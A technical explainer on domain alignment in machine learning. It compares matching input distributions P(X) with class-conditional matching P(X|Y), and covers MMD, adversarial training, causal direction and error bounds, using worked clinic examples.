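# Domain alignment: when to match P(X) and when to match P(X|Y)

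## What can change between domains, and what does alignment match?

Domain alignment is a family of machine-learning methods for classifiers that must work on data from a different setting than their training data, such as another hospital, camera or year. Accuracy can drop severely after such a change. *Domain Generalization*, a survey by Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2021), describes an experiment in which Torralba and Efros trained a classifier to recognise people in Caltech101, a standard image collection. Its accuracy was 99.6% on Caltech101 but 11.8% on LabelMe, another image collection.

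An alignment method trains a network both to predict labels well and to compute internal features whose statistical distribution is the same in every domain, in the hope that a classifier using those features will also work in a new domain. Marginal alignment matches the features over all inputs, while conditional alignment matches them separately within each class. A common rule chooses between them by cause and effect. According to Zhou and colleagues, aligning the distribution of inputs is valid only when the inputs cause the labels. Whether that rule holds depends on which part of the data changes between domains.

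### The parts of a domain

X is the input, such as a chest X-ray, and Y is the label, such as whether the patient has pneumonia. A domain is a joint distribution P(X,Y), which describes how often each combination of input and label occurs, for instance among one hospital's patients. Source domains supply labelled training data, and the target domain is where the model will be used.

In domain adaptation, the learner has labelled source data and unlabelled inputs from the target domain, while in domain generalization it has only the labelled source data. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) sets out this difference alongside several related problems. Zhou and colleagues trace domain generalization to 2011 medical work by Blanchard and colleagues on sorting the cells in patients' blood samples, where each patient is a domain and collecting data from every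 new patient in advance is impractical.

Any joint distribution splits into two factors, and it does so in two ways:

$$P(X,Y) = P(Y|X)\,P(X) = P(X|Y)\,P(Y)$$

In the first version, P(X) is the distribution of inputs regardless of label, and the posterior P(Y|X), which a classifier estimates, is the probability of each label given the input. In the second version, P(Y) is the proportion of each class, and P(X|Y) is the distribution of inputs within each class.

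*Domain Generalization in Machine Learning Models for Wireless Communications* (Akrout, Feriani and colleagues, 2023) uses the factorization P(Y|X)P(X) when inputs cause labels and P(X|Y)P(Y) when labels cause inputs. Both factorizations hold for every joint distribution, so the algebra alone can't establish the causal direction. That direction is extra information, which a causal graph records as an arrow. X → Y means that X is a cause of Y, so intervening to change X would tend to change Y. Y → X means the reverse. For example, if the label is pneumonia and the input is a cough, the arrow is Y → X, because pneumonia causes the cough and suppressing the cough does not cure pneumonia.

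Four names cover the ways in which two domains can differ.

- Covariate shift: P(X) changes and P(Y|X) stays fixed. A hospital starts to see older patients, but a patient of any given age and history runs the same risk as before.
- Label shift: the class proportions P(Y) change and P(X|Y) stays fixed. More people have pneumonia in January than in August, but pneumonia looks the same on the X-ray.
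- Conditional shift: P(X|Y) changes. A new scanner renders the same pneumonia with a different contrast.
- Concept shift: P(Y|X) changes, from whatever source. The same X-ray now goes with different odds of illness.

The literature does not use these names consistently. Label shift is also called target shift, prior shift or prior probability shift, but Zhou and colleagues use "label shift" for a target that has a different set of classes. *Domain Adaptation as a Problem of Inference on Graphical Models* (Zhang, Gong and colleagues, 2020) reserves "conditional shift" for cases where P(Y) stays fixed, and calls a change in both P(Y) and P(X|Y) "generalized target shift". The definition of concept shift varies most. *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) counts a change as concept shift only if P(X) stays fixed, as does the table of shifts in *Learning Neural Models for Natural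 Language Processing* (2021). Under the wider definition above, the categories overlap a lot, and a change in class proportions is usually a concept shift too.

### One symptom, three clinics

Suppose the only input is whether a patient has a symptom that appears in 80% of the ill and 20% of the healthy. At clinic A, half the patients are ill, so the symptom's frequency is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.50, and Bayes' rule gives P(ill | symptom) = 0.40 / 0.50 = 0.80. Clinic B has the same symptom rates among the ill and the healthy, but only 10% of its patients are ill. The symptom's frequency there is 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.26, and P(ill | symptom) = 0.08 / 0.26 ≈ 0.31.

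P(X|Y) is the same at both clinics, but the difference in P(Y) changes both P(X) and P(Y|X). The change in P(Y|X) is large enough to reverse the decision, since a patient with the symptom is probably ill at clinic A but probably healthy at clinic B. Zhang and colleagues state more generally that a change in either P(Y) or P(X|Y) will change both P(X) and P(Y|X). The proportions in the example are plausible. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) opens with a pneumonia model whose August training data contain 0.1% pneumonia cases and which flags 5% of patients in January.

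Zhang and colleagues also describe the opposite case, in which patients' symptoms determine which clinic they attend. Clinic C draws from the same population as clinic A but gets fewer people with the symptom, so the symptom's frequency there is 0.26, as at clinic B. Because patients were sorted only by the symptom, the odds of illness given the symptom (or its absence) are the same as at clinic A.

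| | Clinic A | Clinic B | Clinic C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Share of patients who are ill | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.36 |
| Symptom frequency among the ill | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.58 |
| Symptom frequency among the healthy | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| Symptom frequency overall | 0.50 | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| Probability of illness given the symptom | 0.80 | 0.31 | 0.80 |
| Probability of illness without the symptom | 0.20 | 0.03 | 0.20 |

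Going from A to B is label shift, and going from A to C is covariate shift. The disease causes the symptom in all three places, so the causal direction alone does not determine which shift has occurred. The shift also depends on how patients reach the clinic.

Unlabelled data can't distinguish clinic B from clinic C either. Someone who built a classifier at clinic A and then received unlabelled records from B or C would see the symptom's frequency fall from 0.50 to 0.26 in both cases. The old classifier is still right at C, but at B it is badly wrong about everyone with the symptom. Lipton and colleagues state that adaptation is impossible without assumptions about how the joint distribution changes.

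The distinction between covariate shift and label shift matters less when the input fully determines the label, as a clear photograph of a cat more or less does. P(Y|X) is then 0 or 1 for every input, so a shift in class proportions cannot change it. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) notes that covariate shift and label shift can both hold in such cases, even when Y causes X. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026), however, treats labels as random given the input, on the grounds that hidden common causes and label noise are common in practice.

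Domains can also undergo both changes one after the other. *Factorizable joint shift revisited* (2026) studies shifts in which the ratio of target to source probability is a function of x times a function of y. Any such shift amounts to a label shift followed by a covariate shift, or the other way round.

### Features, a classifier and a penalty

A neural network classifier has two stages. A featurizer turns the input into a list of numbers φ(X), called the representation, and a usually much smaller classifier w turns φ(X) into a prediction, so the whole model is f(x) = w(φ(x)). Ordinary training adjusts both stages to reduce the average prediction error on the pooled source data, and its technical name is empirical risk minimization. Alignment adds one term:

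$$\text{loss} = \text{prediction error on labelled source data} + \lambda \cdot D$$

Here D measures how much the distribution of φ(X) differs between domains, and the weight λ sets how much additional prediction error is acceptable for a better match. When λ is zero, the objective reduces to empirical risk minimization.

In domain adaptation, D can compare the sources with the target, because a comparison over all inputs needs no labels. Domain generalization has no target data, so D compares the sources with one another. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that features that match across the sources may still not match in a target that differs in some new way.

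### Maximum mean discrepancy

One standard choice of D comes from a statistical test of whether two samples have the same distribution. Choose a function, average it over each sample and compare the averages. If the true averages differ, so do the distributions. But a single function can easily miss a difference, so Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues (2012), in *A Kernel Two-Sample Test*, take the largest gap over a whole family F of functions, and call it the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

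$$\text{MMD}(p,q) = \sup_{g \in F}\big(E_{a\sim p}[g(a)] - E_{b\sim q}[g(b)]\big)$$

Searching through a family of functions sounds expensive. Gretton and colleagues avoid the search by building the family from a kernel k(a,b), which is a similarity score for pairs of points. The Gaussian kernel, for example, is 1 for identical points and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The squared discrepancy then has a closed form:

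$$\text{MMD}^2 = E[k(a,a')] + E[k(b,b')] - 2\,E[k(a,b)]$$

where a and a′ are independent draws from one domain's features, and b and b′ from the other's. That is the average similarity inside the first domain, plus the average similarity inside the second, minus twice the average similarity across the two. When the distributions are equal, the three averages agree and the result is zero.

With a Gaussian kernel, the maximum mean discrepancy is zero only when the two distributions are equal. Gretton and colleagues mention that a polynomial kernel of degree two cannot distinguish distributions that have the same mean and variance but differ in how heavy their tails are. CORAL, a related penalty that Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz include in their comparison of methods, matches only means and covariances, so it misses similar differences.

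Each training step takes a batch of examples from every domain, computes their features, puts the sample averages into the formula and adjusts φ to reduce the result. Long, Cao and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Transferable Features with Deep Adaptation Networks*, did this with AlexNet, an image network with five convolutional layers and then three fully connected ones. They froze the first three layers, whose features tend to transfer anyway, fine-tuned the next two, and put an MMD penalty on each of the three fully connected layers, where features are most specific to the training data. Comparing every pair of examples takes computation that grows with the square of their number, so they used an estimate whose computation grows only linearly.

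For clinics A and B, let φ be the symptom itself, coded 0 or 1, so the kernel is k(a,b) = ab. The squared discrepancy is 0.2500 + 0.0676 − 0.2600 = 0.0576, which equals (0.50 − 0.26)², the squared difference between the clinics' symptom rates.

### A domain discriminator

Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues (2015), in *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks*, replaced the formula with a second classifier. Their network, DANN, has a feature extractor (the φ above), a label predictor, and a domain discriminator that receives φ(X) and guesses which domain the example came from. If a capable discriminator can do no better than chance, the feature distributions must be close. In outline, a training step goes as follows:

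1. Source and target examples pass through the feature extractor.
2. The label predictor makes predictions for the source examples, whose labels are available, and the discriminator makes predictions for all of them.
3. The label predictor's weights move so as to reduce the label error, and the discriminator's weights move so as to reduce the domain error.
4. The feature extractor's weights move so as to reduce the label error and *raise* the domain error.

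In symbols, the objective is

$$E(\theta_f,\theta_y,\theta_d) = L_{\text{label}}(\theta_f,\theta_y) - \lambda\,L_{\text{domain}}(\theta_f,\theta_d)$$

The extractor's weights θ_f and the label predictor's weights θ_y minimise E, while the discriminator's weights θ_d maximise it, so the solution is a saddle point of E. Ganin and colleagues reach it with standard software by placing a gradient reversal layer between the extractor and the discriminator. The layer leaves the features unchanged in the forward pass and multiplies the gradient by −1 in the backward pass, which produces the opposing update in step 4.

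"Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks" illustrates the method on a toy problem. The source data were two interlocking half-moons of points, with 150 points in each class, and the target data were a new sample of the same shapes rotated by 35 degrees. A standard network with 15 hidden units separated the source classes but misclassified some target points. The adversarial version classified both domains perfectly. The source and target had the same class proportions, which is a favourable condition for the method.

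Clinics A and B do not meet that condition. Given equal numbers of patients from each, the best discriminator predicts A for patients with the symptom and B for those without it, and is right 62% of the time.

### The same penalties, class by class

Either penalty becomes conditional if we group the examples by label and compare domains within each group. *Domain Generalization using Causal Matching* (Mahajan, Tople and Sharma, 2020) states the aim as making φ(X) independent of the domain given Y.

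For MMD, this means computing the discrepancy between two domains' ill patients, doing the same for their healthy patients, and adding the results. *Domain Generalization via Conditional Invariant Representations* (Li, Gong and colleagues, 2018) uses a version that handles any number of source domains. It represents each class in each domain by its kernel average, then penalises the spread of those averages around the class's mean over all domains.

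Matching P(X|Y) with the adversarial method takes a separate domain classifier for each class. *A Causal Framework to Unify Common Domain Generalization Approaches* (2023) describes C-DANN, the conditional version of DANN, as combining these with a label classifier and one more domain classifier for the pooled features, after reweighting every class to an equal share. Li and colleagues include the same reweighted pool in their kernel method because matching a class on its own overfits when it has few examples in a domain. The pooled term adds data without reintroducing differences in class proportions.

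In both clinics A and B, the symptom's frequency is 0.80 among the ill and 0.20 among the healthy. The conditional MMD is therefore zero, so class-by-class matching has nothing to correct, and a discriminator for either class can do no better than chance at telling the clinics apart. The marginal penalty on the same feature was 0.0576. With this one input, only a constant φ reduces the marginal penalty to zero, and it discards the symptom.

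Conditional alignment, though, needs labels in every domain it compares. Domain generalization has them because all its source domains are labelled, but in domain adaptation the target domain has no labels. Li and colleagues mention a workaround that replaces the missing labels with the model's own predictions from the previous round, which works only as well as those predictions do. Conditional alignment is also harder with many classes, because each class needs enough examples in each domain for a comparison. Nguyen, Gal and colleagues (2021), in *Domain Invariant Representation Learning with Domain Density Transformations*, criticise existing class-by-class methods for either scaling poorly with the number of classes or performing weakly on real image datasets.

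### How the two targets relate

The features of a domain are a mixture of the features of its classes, each weighted by the class's share:

$$P(\varphi) = \sum_y P(\varphi|y)\,P(y)$$

If conditional alignment makes P(φ|y) the same in all domains, and the class proportions P(y) are also the same, then every term in the sum is the same, and so is the total, P(φ). Conditional alignment therefore implies marginal alignment when class proportions are equal across domains. For example, 10% of patients could be ill in every clinic; the classes don't have to be equally common. Under the same conditions, Bayes' rule implies that the posterior P(Y|φ), which the classifier on top of φ needs, is the same in all domains.

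In practice, training matches distributions only approximately, and *On the benefits of representation regularization in invariance based domain generalization* (2021) proves a version of the result for this case. It assumes that each class makes up the same share of every domain, and resampling can ensure this. If the class-conditional feature distributions differ between domains by at most κ in total variation distance, the average gap between the marginals is at most κ, and the average gap between the posteriors is at most a constant times κ.

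The converse fails, because a sum can stay the same while its terms change. At clinic D, as at clinic A, half the patients are ill, but at D the symptom appears in 20% of the ill and 80% of the healthy. The symptom's overall frequency is 0.50 at both clinics, so the marginal penalty is zero and the discriminator does no better than chance. Yet a classifier that is right for 80% of patients at A is right for only 20% at D. Nguyen and colleagues give a geometric example in which the inputs lie evenly on a circle of radius 2 in one domain and radius 3 in the other, and φ divides each point by its distance from the centre. This spreads both domains evenly around the same unit circle, so the marginals match perfectly. But the labels are arranged differently around the two circles, and accuracy in the target falls to 0%.

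"Conditional alignment" can mean two things. Nguyen and colleagues use it for matching P(Y|φ), the distribution of the label given the features. This report uses it for matching P(φ|Y), as above. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019) describes conditional adaptation methods this way, with one invariance for each value of the label. When class proportions are equal across domains, matching P(φ|Y) has the same effect as matching both P(φ) and P(Y|φ), but not the same effect as matching only one of them.

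When class proportions differ, the mixture identity turns the two targets against each other. With two classes and perfect conditional alignment, the gap between the marginals of domains S and T is

$$P_S(\varphi) - P_T(\varphi) = (\pi_S - \pi_T)\,\big[P(\varphi|\text{ill}) - P(\varphi|\text{healthy})\big]$$

where π is the share of patients who are ill. For clinics A and B and the symptom, this is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24, the gap between 0.50 and 0.26. It vanishes only if the proportions agree or if the features look the same in the ill and the healthy, in which case they are useless for telling them apart. *When Invariant Representation Learning Meets Label Shift* (2024) describes marginal and conditional invariance as mutually exclusive under label shift. With three or more classes there is some room for exceptions: features that separate the healthy from the ill, but not flu from a cold, stay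 aligned in both senses if only the mix of flu and colds changes.

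## Why would causal direction decide what to align?

The rule linking alignment to causal direction comes from an argument by Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues in *On Causal and Anticausal Learning* (2012). They studied the simplest case, with one cause C, one effect E and no hidden variable that influences both. The effect is a function of the cause and random noise. Together, the function and the noise determine P(E|C), which the paper calls the mechanism.

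### Independence of cause and mechanism

Their central assumption is that the mechanism, P(E|C), is independent of the distribution of the cause, P(C). Neither contains information about the other, so if one changes, there is no reason to expect the other to change too. C and E can still be strongly correlated. Schölkopf and colleagues give the example of gene splicing. Species differ in their genomic sequences, but the basic splicing machinery may have stayed much the same through evolution, so a model of it might carry over from one species to another.

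*Causal Direction of Data Collection Matters* (Jin, von Kügelgen et al., 2021) gives a more everyday example, in which one person writes a question and another answers it. We could replace either person without changing how the other works. The paper also mentions that this assumption is doubtful in a classroom, where a teacher who knows the pupil may adjust the question.

The independence holds in one direction only. P(E) and P(C|E) both depend on the same two ingredients, P(C) and P(E|C), so they usually change together. Clinics A and B show how. With their symptom rates of 0.8 and 0.2 and a share π of patients ill, the symptom's frequency is s = 0.2 + 0.6π, and the probability of illness given the symptom is 0.8π/s. Eliminating π gives

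$$P(\text{ill}\,|\,\text{symptom}) = \frac{0.8\,(s-0.2)}{0.6\,s}$$

so as long as the mechanism stays fixed, the frequency of the effect determines the odds of the cause.

In causal prediction, the input X causes the label Y, so P(Y|X) is the mechanism. A change in P(X) gives no reason to expect a change in P(Y|X). If P(X) changes and P(Y|X) stays fixed, the change is called covariate shift.

In anticausal prediction, Y is the cause and X is the effect. Schölkopf and colleagues give the example of handwritten digits, where a person's intention to write a 7 produces the image. The mechanism is now P(X|Y), while P(Y|X) can change when P(Y) does. They therefore recommend modelling P(X|Y) first and deriving P(Y|X) from it with Bayes' rule.

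This is only a default expectation. A mechanism can change on its own, and data collection can tie the two parts together. In Clinic C, for example, the symptom determines who attends, so P(Y|X) stays fixed even though Y causes X. Schölkopf and colleagues acknowledge that selecting a sample by an effect can create this dependence.

### Evidence for the asymmetry

The principle implies that semi-supervised learning, which adds unlabelled inputs from the same domain to a small labelled set, should help in anticausal problems but not in causal ones. The extra inputs improve the estimate of P(X), but in causal problems P(X) should carry no information about P(Y|X), so a better estimate should not improve prediction.

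Schölkopf and colleagues checked this against published results. They sorted one collection of 31 regression datasets by causal direction before looking at the outcomes. Unlabelled data reduced the error in all seven anticausal datasets (p = 0.016) but made little difference in the nine causal ones (p = 0.65). They acknowledge that the sorting was subjective, and the remaining datasets were too unclear to classify.

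Jin and colleagues did the same for language tasks on a larger scale. Semi-supervised learning improved performance by an average of 1.70 points in 50 anticausal cases and 0.04 points in 55 causal ones. They also controlled the direction experimentally by enciphering English text and adding noise to whichever side served as the effect. Unlabelled data raised the translation score by 38 points when the model predicted the cause and by 2 to 4 points when it predicted the effect.

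A further test used compression. If the cause and the mechanism share no information, the shortest description of a dataset should encode the cause first and then the effect given the cause. Jin and colleagues compared both orders on six sets of translated sentences with known originals. The causal order gave the shorter description in five. The exception was French translated into English, one of the smaller sets.

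I would not push this too far in either direction — the pattern is there, but it has exceptions.

*From Statistical to Causal Learning* (2022) concludes that semi-supervised learning should be impossible in causal problems. In *Causality matters in medical imaging* (2019), Castro, Walker and Glocker agree that P(X) is uninformative in these problems in theory, but point out that unlabelled data can still lower an imperfect model's variance.

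Jin and colleagues also compared published gains from domain adaptation, which averaged 5.18 points in 22 causal cases and 1.26 in 11 anticausal ones. That fits the idea that P(Y|X) is more stable when X causes Y. But these studies used a small labelled sample from the target, and Jin and colleagues left out adaptation with unlabelled target data, where alignment methods are mostly used. So the comparison supports the asymmetry but doesn't test whether alignment is a good response to it.

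### From stable mechanisms to a rule for alignment

In their survey, Zhou and colleagues apply the argument to alignment. Researchers in domain generalization commonly assume that P(X) shifts while P(Y|X) stays relatively stable, so many methods match the marginal distributions of the source domains. According to the survey, this is valid only when X causes Y, because P(Y|X) is then not coupled with P(X). When Y causes X, a shift in P(X) also affects P(Y|X), so some methods match P(X|Y) instead and assume that P(Y) does not change.

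Taken literally, "only when" gives a necessary condition, so matching P(X) is wrong if Y causes X. The independence principle doesn't support the converse, that we should match P(X) whenever X causes Y, for two reasons.

### If P(Y|X) is stable, the old classifier already works

Suppose that X causes Y and that P(Y|X) is the same in source and target. The best prediction for any given input is then the same in both domains, so alignment cannot improve a classifier that has learned P(Y|X) correctly for all the inputs that occur in the target. Castro and colleagues call this case directly transportable, meaning that a predictor estimated in one domain is equally valid in the other.

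Alignment can even increase the target error here. Suppose the only input is whether a patient is over 65, and age affects the risk of illness, so that 70% of older patients are ill but only 10% of younger ones. Older patients make up 20% of the source clinic and 60% of the target clinic. Ordinary training produces a classifier that predicts illness only for older patients. It is wrong for 22% of patients in the target, and no classifier that sees only age can do better. But because the age distribution differs between the clinics, only a constant φ makes the marginal penalty zero. The classifier must then give everyone the same prediction. It predicts "healthy" because most source patients are healthy, and is wrong for 46% of patients in the target.

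Ordinary training can still fail when P(Y|X) is stable, mainly because the model is too simple or the data too few to fit P(Y|X) everywhere. Schölkopf and colleagues warn that a simple function may fit well where most source inputs lie and badly where most target inputs lie. According to Castro and colleagues, the usual remedy is to weight each training example by the ratio of target to source density at x. This makes the model fit best where the target's inputs lie, and it keeps the information in X.

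The other way is that the target contains inputs unlike any in the source. *Invariant Risk Minimization* considers mapping such inputs to features whose range is the same in all the training domains, and discusses the idea's shortcomings in an appendix. A stable P(Y|X) doesn't help much here, because it doesn't constrain how labels in the new region relate to labels in the old one. For example, the circles of radius 2 and 3, where perfect alignment failed, share no points, so a single fixed P(Y|X) can generate the labels on both.

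### A stable P(Y|X) does not make P(Y|φ(X)) stable

The classifier in an alignment method acts on φ(X), so what it needs is a stable P(Y|φ(X)). This is an average of P(Y|X) over all the inputs that φ maps to the same value:

$$P(Y\,|\,\varphi(X)=z) = \sum_{x:\,\varphi(x)=z} P(Y|x)\,P(x\,|\,\varphi(X)=z)$$

The weights in the average come from P(X), so a change in P(X) can change the average even though every P(Y|x) stays the same.

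For example, let X consist of two independent yes/no features, X1 and X2, and let Y = X1 OR X2. X causes Y, and P(Y|X) is fixed and free of noise. Now let φ(X) = X1. If X1 = 1, then Y = 1 for certain. If X1 = 0, then Y equals X2, so

$$P(Y=1\,|\,X_1=0) = P(X_2=1)$$

which moves with the distribution of X2.

Suppose X1 = 1 half the time in both domains, while X2 = 1 in 10% of source cases and 90% of target cases. The distribution of φ(X) = X1 is the same in both, so the marginal penalty is zero. The best source classifier built on φ(X) predicts Y = X1. It is wrong only when X1 = 0 and X2 = 1, which happens in 5% of source cases but 45% of target cases. A classifier that uses both features is never wrong in either domain.

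The marginal penalty favours the worse choice. If φ is the correct answer, X1 OR X2, it equals 1 with frequency 0.55 in the source and 0.95 in the target, so the squared discrepancy with the linear kernel used for the clinics is 0.16. Using X1 alone adds 0.05 to the source error but incurs no penalty, so the training objective is lower for X1 once λ exceeds about 0.31.

Class-by-class matching would get this example right, if labels were available in both domains. Among cases with Y = 1, the frequency of X1 falls from 0.91 to 0.53, so φ = X1 incurs a conditional penalty, while φ = X1 OR X2 incurs none. The rule reserves conditional matching for problems where Y causes X, but here it finds the perfect classifier in a problem where X causes Y. (Some linear models, which the next section covers, contradict the rule as well.)

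P(Y|φ(X)) is safe if φ keeps all the information in X about Y, because then P(Y|φ(X)) equals P(Y|X). But a marginal penalty removes features whose distribution differs between domains, and those features may cause Y.

### The anticausal half of the rule

The advice to match P(X|Y) when Y causes X has a similar weakness. By the independence principle, a change in P(Y) gives no reason to expect a change in P(X|Y). If P(X|Y) stays fixed, as it does between clinics A and B, conditional alignment has nothing to correct. The errors come from the change in P(Y), which the rule assumes does not happen. *The Causal Structure of Domain Invariant Supervised Representation Learning* (2022) makes the related point that in anticausal problems, usually no single predictor is best in every domain, because P(Y) can shift.

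Conditional alignment has something to do only when P(X|Y) changes, and knowing that Y causes X does not reveal whether that will happen.

### How much each kind of data helps

*On Causality in Domain Adaptation and Semi-Supervised Learning* (Wu, Gong and colleagues, 2024) puts the independence principle into a statistical model and derives how quickly a learner can improve given m labelled source examples and n unlabelled target inputs. The measure is the learner's excess risk, which is its expected loss in the target minus that of a predictor based on the true target distribution. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the correct label.

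When X causes Y, X takes one of k values, and each value has its own parameter for the distribution of Y. When Y causes X, each of the k′ classes has its own parameter for the distribution of X, and there is one more parameter for the class proportions.

| Direction | What differs in the target | Labelled source data help | Unlabelled target data help | Rate of the excess risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
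| X causes Y | Nothing, or only the inputs | Yes | No | k/m |
| X causes Y | The posterior, with or without the inputs | No | No | Does not go to zero |
| Y causes X | Nothing | Yes | Yes | (k′ + 1)/(m + n) |
| Y causes X | Only the class proportions | Yes | Yes | 1/n + k′/(m + n) |
| Y causes X | Only the inputs within each class | Yes | Yes | k′/n + 1/(m + n) |
| Y causes X | Both of these | No | Yes | (k′ + 1)/n |

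The rates depend on the number of parameters and on which data provide information about each. Under label shift, for instance, both datasets help to estimate the k′ parameters of P(X|Y), but only the target inputs provide information about the target's class proportions, so the 1/n term remains however many source labels there are. In a simulation with n fixed at 2,000, Wu and colleagues increased m to 16,000, and the excess risk levelled off above zero.

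The row with k/m matters most for alignment. Wu and colleagues prove that no algorithm can achieve better worst-case rates than theirs. So when X causes Y and only P(X) shifts, unlabelled target inputs can't improve the rate, and these are the data that marginal alignment adds in domain adaptation. Unlabelled target inputs do help when Y causes X, but the rule there is not to match P(X). They help because the difference in P(X) provides information about the target, and matching P(X) is meant to remove that difference.

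The result follows from the independence principle, so it is not evidence for it. The parameters of P(X) and P(Y|X) are assumed to be unrelated from the start. The result also needs strong assumptions. The family of distributions must be known in advance, and when X causes Y, the source must cover the target's inputs. When Y causes X, the unlabelled target inputs must be enough to identify the parameters, though not necessarily which class is which. Wu and colleagues call this a strong condition in general. It fails for the clinics, because many combinations of the share of ill patients and the symptom rates in each class give the same symptom frequency of 0.26. That frequency is informative about the share of ill patients only if the symptom rates carry over from the source.

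Real images only partly fit the theory. Wu and colleagues modelled handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset as a mixture of Gaussian distributions. With 100 labelled images, the model distinguished 2s from 5s with 89.6% accuracy, and adding 500 unlabelled images raised this to 99.1%. Adding 500 labelled source digits from a US postal dataset raised accuracy on 2s and 5s to 97.1% but cut accuracy on 4s and 7s from 85.4% to 52.5%. Under the theory, source data never hurt. Wu and colleagues attribute the drop to the Gaussian model, which only approximates real digits.

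### Does the image cause the label?

Applying the rule requires knowing whether X causes Y or Y causes X, and researchers disagree about this for the most common kind of data. Schölkopf and colleagues regard digit recognition as anticausal, since the writer's intention comes before the image. *Causality for Machine Learning* (2019) describes anticausal problems as more frequent in practice than causal ones.

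"Invariant Risk Minimization" ends with a dialogue between two fictional students, Eric and Irma. Eric argues that in most supervised learning the image causes the label, because people assigned the label after looking at the image. Datasets often combine the judgements of several annotators, which makes the label nearly deterministic given the image. If annotators everywhere follow the same process, he concludes, P(Y|X) is stable. Irma replies that this would explain why ordinary training works so well, but that the problem may be anticausal when the input is an X-ray and the label is a biopsy result, since nobody derived that label from the image.

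*Nonlinear Invariant Risk Minimization* (2021) objects to Eric's view on the grounds that learned mappings from images to labels are often unstable across domains and easy to fool. But this is evidence about trained classifiers, which can be unstable because they approximate a stable P(Y|X) poorly. The paper also cites the success of semi-supervised learning on images as support for the anticausal view, but its preferred explanation is a third possibility, in which hidden variables cause both the image and the label. Semi-supervised learning should help in both the anticausal and hidden-variable cases, so its success can't distinguish between them.

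The two sides are partly talking about different labels, one being the digit the writer meant and the other the digit an annotator saw. For a clear 7, the two labels agree, and P(Y|X) is close to 0 or 1 for both. For a scrawl that could be a 1 or a 7, the odds that the writer meant 7 depend on how often people write 7s in that domain, while the annotator's reading depends mainly on the image.

To find the causal direction, Castro and colleagues ask whether the label would have been different if someone had digitally edited the image beforehand. A dermatologist who labels a photographed skin lesion "benign", "suspicious" or "malignant" might have chosen differently after such an edit, so the image causes that label. A biopsy label for the same photograph would not have changed, so in that case the disease, for which the biopsy stands in, causes the image. A tumour outline that a radiologist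 draws on a scan is like the dermatologist's label, because the scan causes it. Labels taken from radiology reports are harder to place, because the radiologist may also have relied on blood tests or other results.

For language data, Jin and colleagues determine causal direction by looking at which variable came first and whether someone produced the other from it. Summarization is causal, since the article comes before the summary. Predicting the sentiment of a review is anticausal, because the writer's opinion led to the text. Question answering can be either. For the SQuAD dataset, annotators started from a passage and wrote questions about it, so predicting the answer is anticausal. Natural Questions started from search queries, so the same task is causal. Translation datasets often mix sentences that originated in either language. Jin and colleagues recommend recording the direction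 for each pair, and *Causality for Natural Language Processing* (2025) repeats the advice.

Some inputs contain both causes and effects of the label. A patient's record might list smoking, which can cause lung disease, and a cough, which the disease can cause. The rule doesn't cover these inputs, because neither of its two cases applies to X as a whole. *Semi-Generative Modelling* (2018) develops an adaptation method for them. In *Semi-Supervised Learning under General Causal Models*, Moore, Shim and colleagues (2025) also start from the observation that real causal relations can be more complex than X causing Y or Y causing X.

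Knowing the causal direction is not enough to identify the kind of shift. In Castro and colleagues' scheme, a causal problem can involve a change in the patient population, which leaves P(Y|X) unchanged, or a change in how annotators label, which alters it. An anticausal problem can involve a change in how common the disease is or in how it shows up in the body. A new scanner can affect either kind of problem. With their checklist for medical imaging studies, researchers therefore identify the causal direction first, and then, in separate steps, what differs between the datasets and how people selected the cases.

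## When does matching P(X) keep a classifier accurate?

Most theoretical arguments for marginal alignment go back to an upper bound on target error from *A theory of learning from different domains* by Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010). The bound is the sum of the source error, the divergence between the two input distributions, and the error of the best single classifier for both domains. Alignment training reduces the first two terms. It can also increase the third without anyone noticing, because measuring that term requires target labels.

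### The bound and its proof

Let H be the set of classifiers from which the learner chooses, and let ε_S(h) and ε_T(h) be the error rates of a classifier h in the source and the target. For every h in H,

$$\varepsilon_T(h) \le \varepsilon_S(h) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,d_{H\Delta H}(S,T) + \lambda$$

Here λ is the joint error, the smallest sum of source and target error that any one classifier in H achieves. Two classifiers in H may disagree on a different share of source inputs than of target inputs. The divergence d is twice the largest gap between these shares over all pairs in H.

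The divergence does not depend on labels, so unlabelled inputs are enough to estimate it. Ben-David and colleagues do this by training a classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs. The more mistakes it makes, the smaller the divergence. The domain discriminator in DANN has the same role.

The proof is short. Let h\* be the best joint classifier. In the target, the error of h is at most the error of h\* plus the rate at which h and h\* disagree. By the definition of d, that disagreement rate is at most ½d higher in the target than in the source. And in the source, h and h\* can disagree only where one of them is wrong, so they disagree at most ε_S(h) + ε_S(h\*) of the time. Adding these up gives the bound. (With finite samples there is one more term, which shrinks as the samples of unlabelled inputs grow.)

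Causal direction plays no part in the argument. The bound holds whether X causes Y or Y causes X.

### How alignment can raise the joint error

The bound also applies to features, with φ(X) in place of X. But λ is then the error of the best joint classifier that uses only φ(X), so it changes whenever training changes φ.

In the earlier example with age, older patients make up 20% of patients at the source clinic and 60% at the target clinic. At both clinics, 70% of older patients and 10% of younger ones are ill. The marginal penalty replaces φ = age with a constant φ.

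| | φ = age | φ constant |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Source error | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| Half the divergence | 0.40 | 0 |
| Joint error λ | 0.36 | 0.68 |
| Upper bound on target error | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Actual target error | 0.22 | 0.46 |

Alignment reduces the part of the bound that we can measure during training, the source error plus half the divergence, from 0.54 to 0.22. The joint error rises by the same amount, so with these numbers the bound stays the same. The target error more than doubles.

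Johansson, Sontag and Ranganath (2019), in *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations*, prove that fixing φ never increases the largest gap in disagreement and never reduces the error of the best joint classifier. Any classifier that acts on φ(X) is also a classifier of X, so fixing φ leaves fewer pairs of classifiers to compare and fewer candidates for the best joint classifier. Minimising source error plus a marginal penalty is therefore not the same as minimising the bound.

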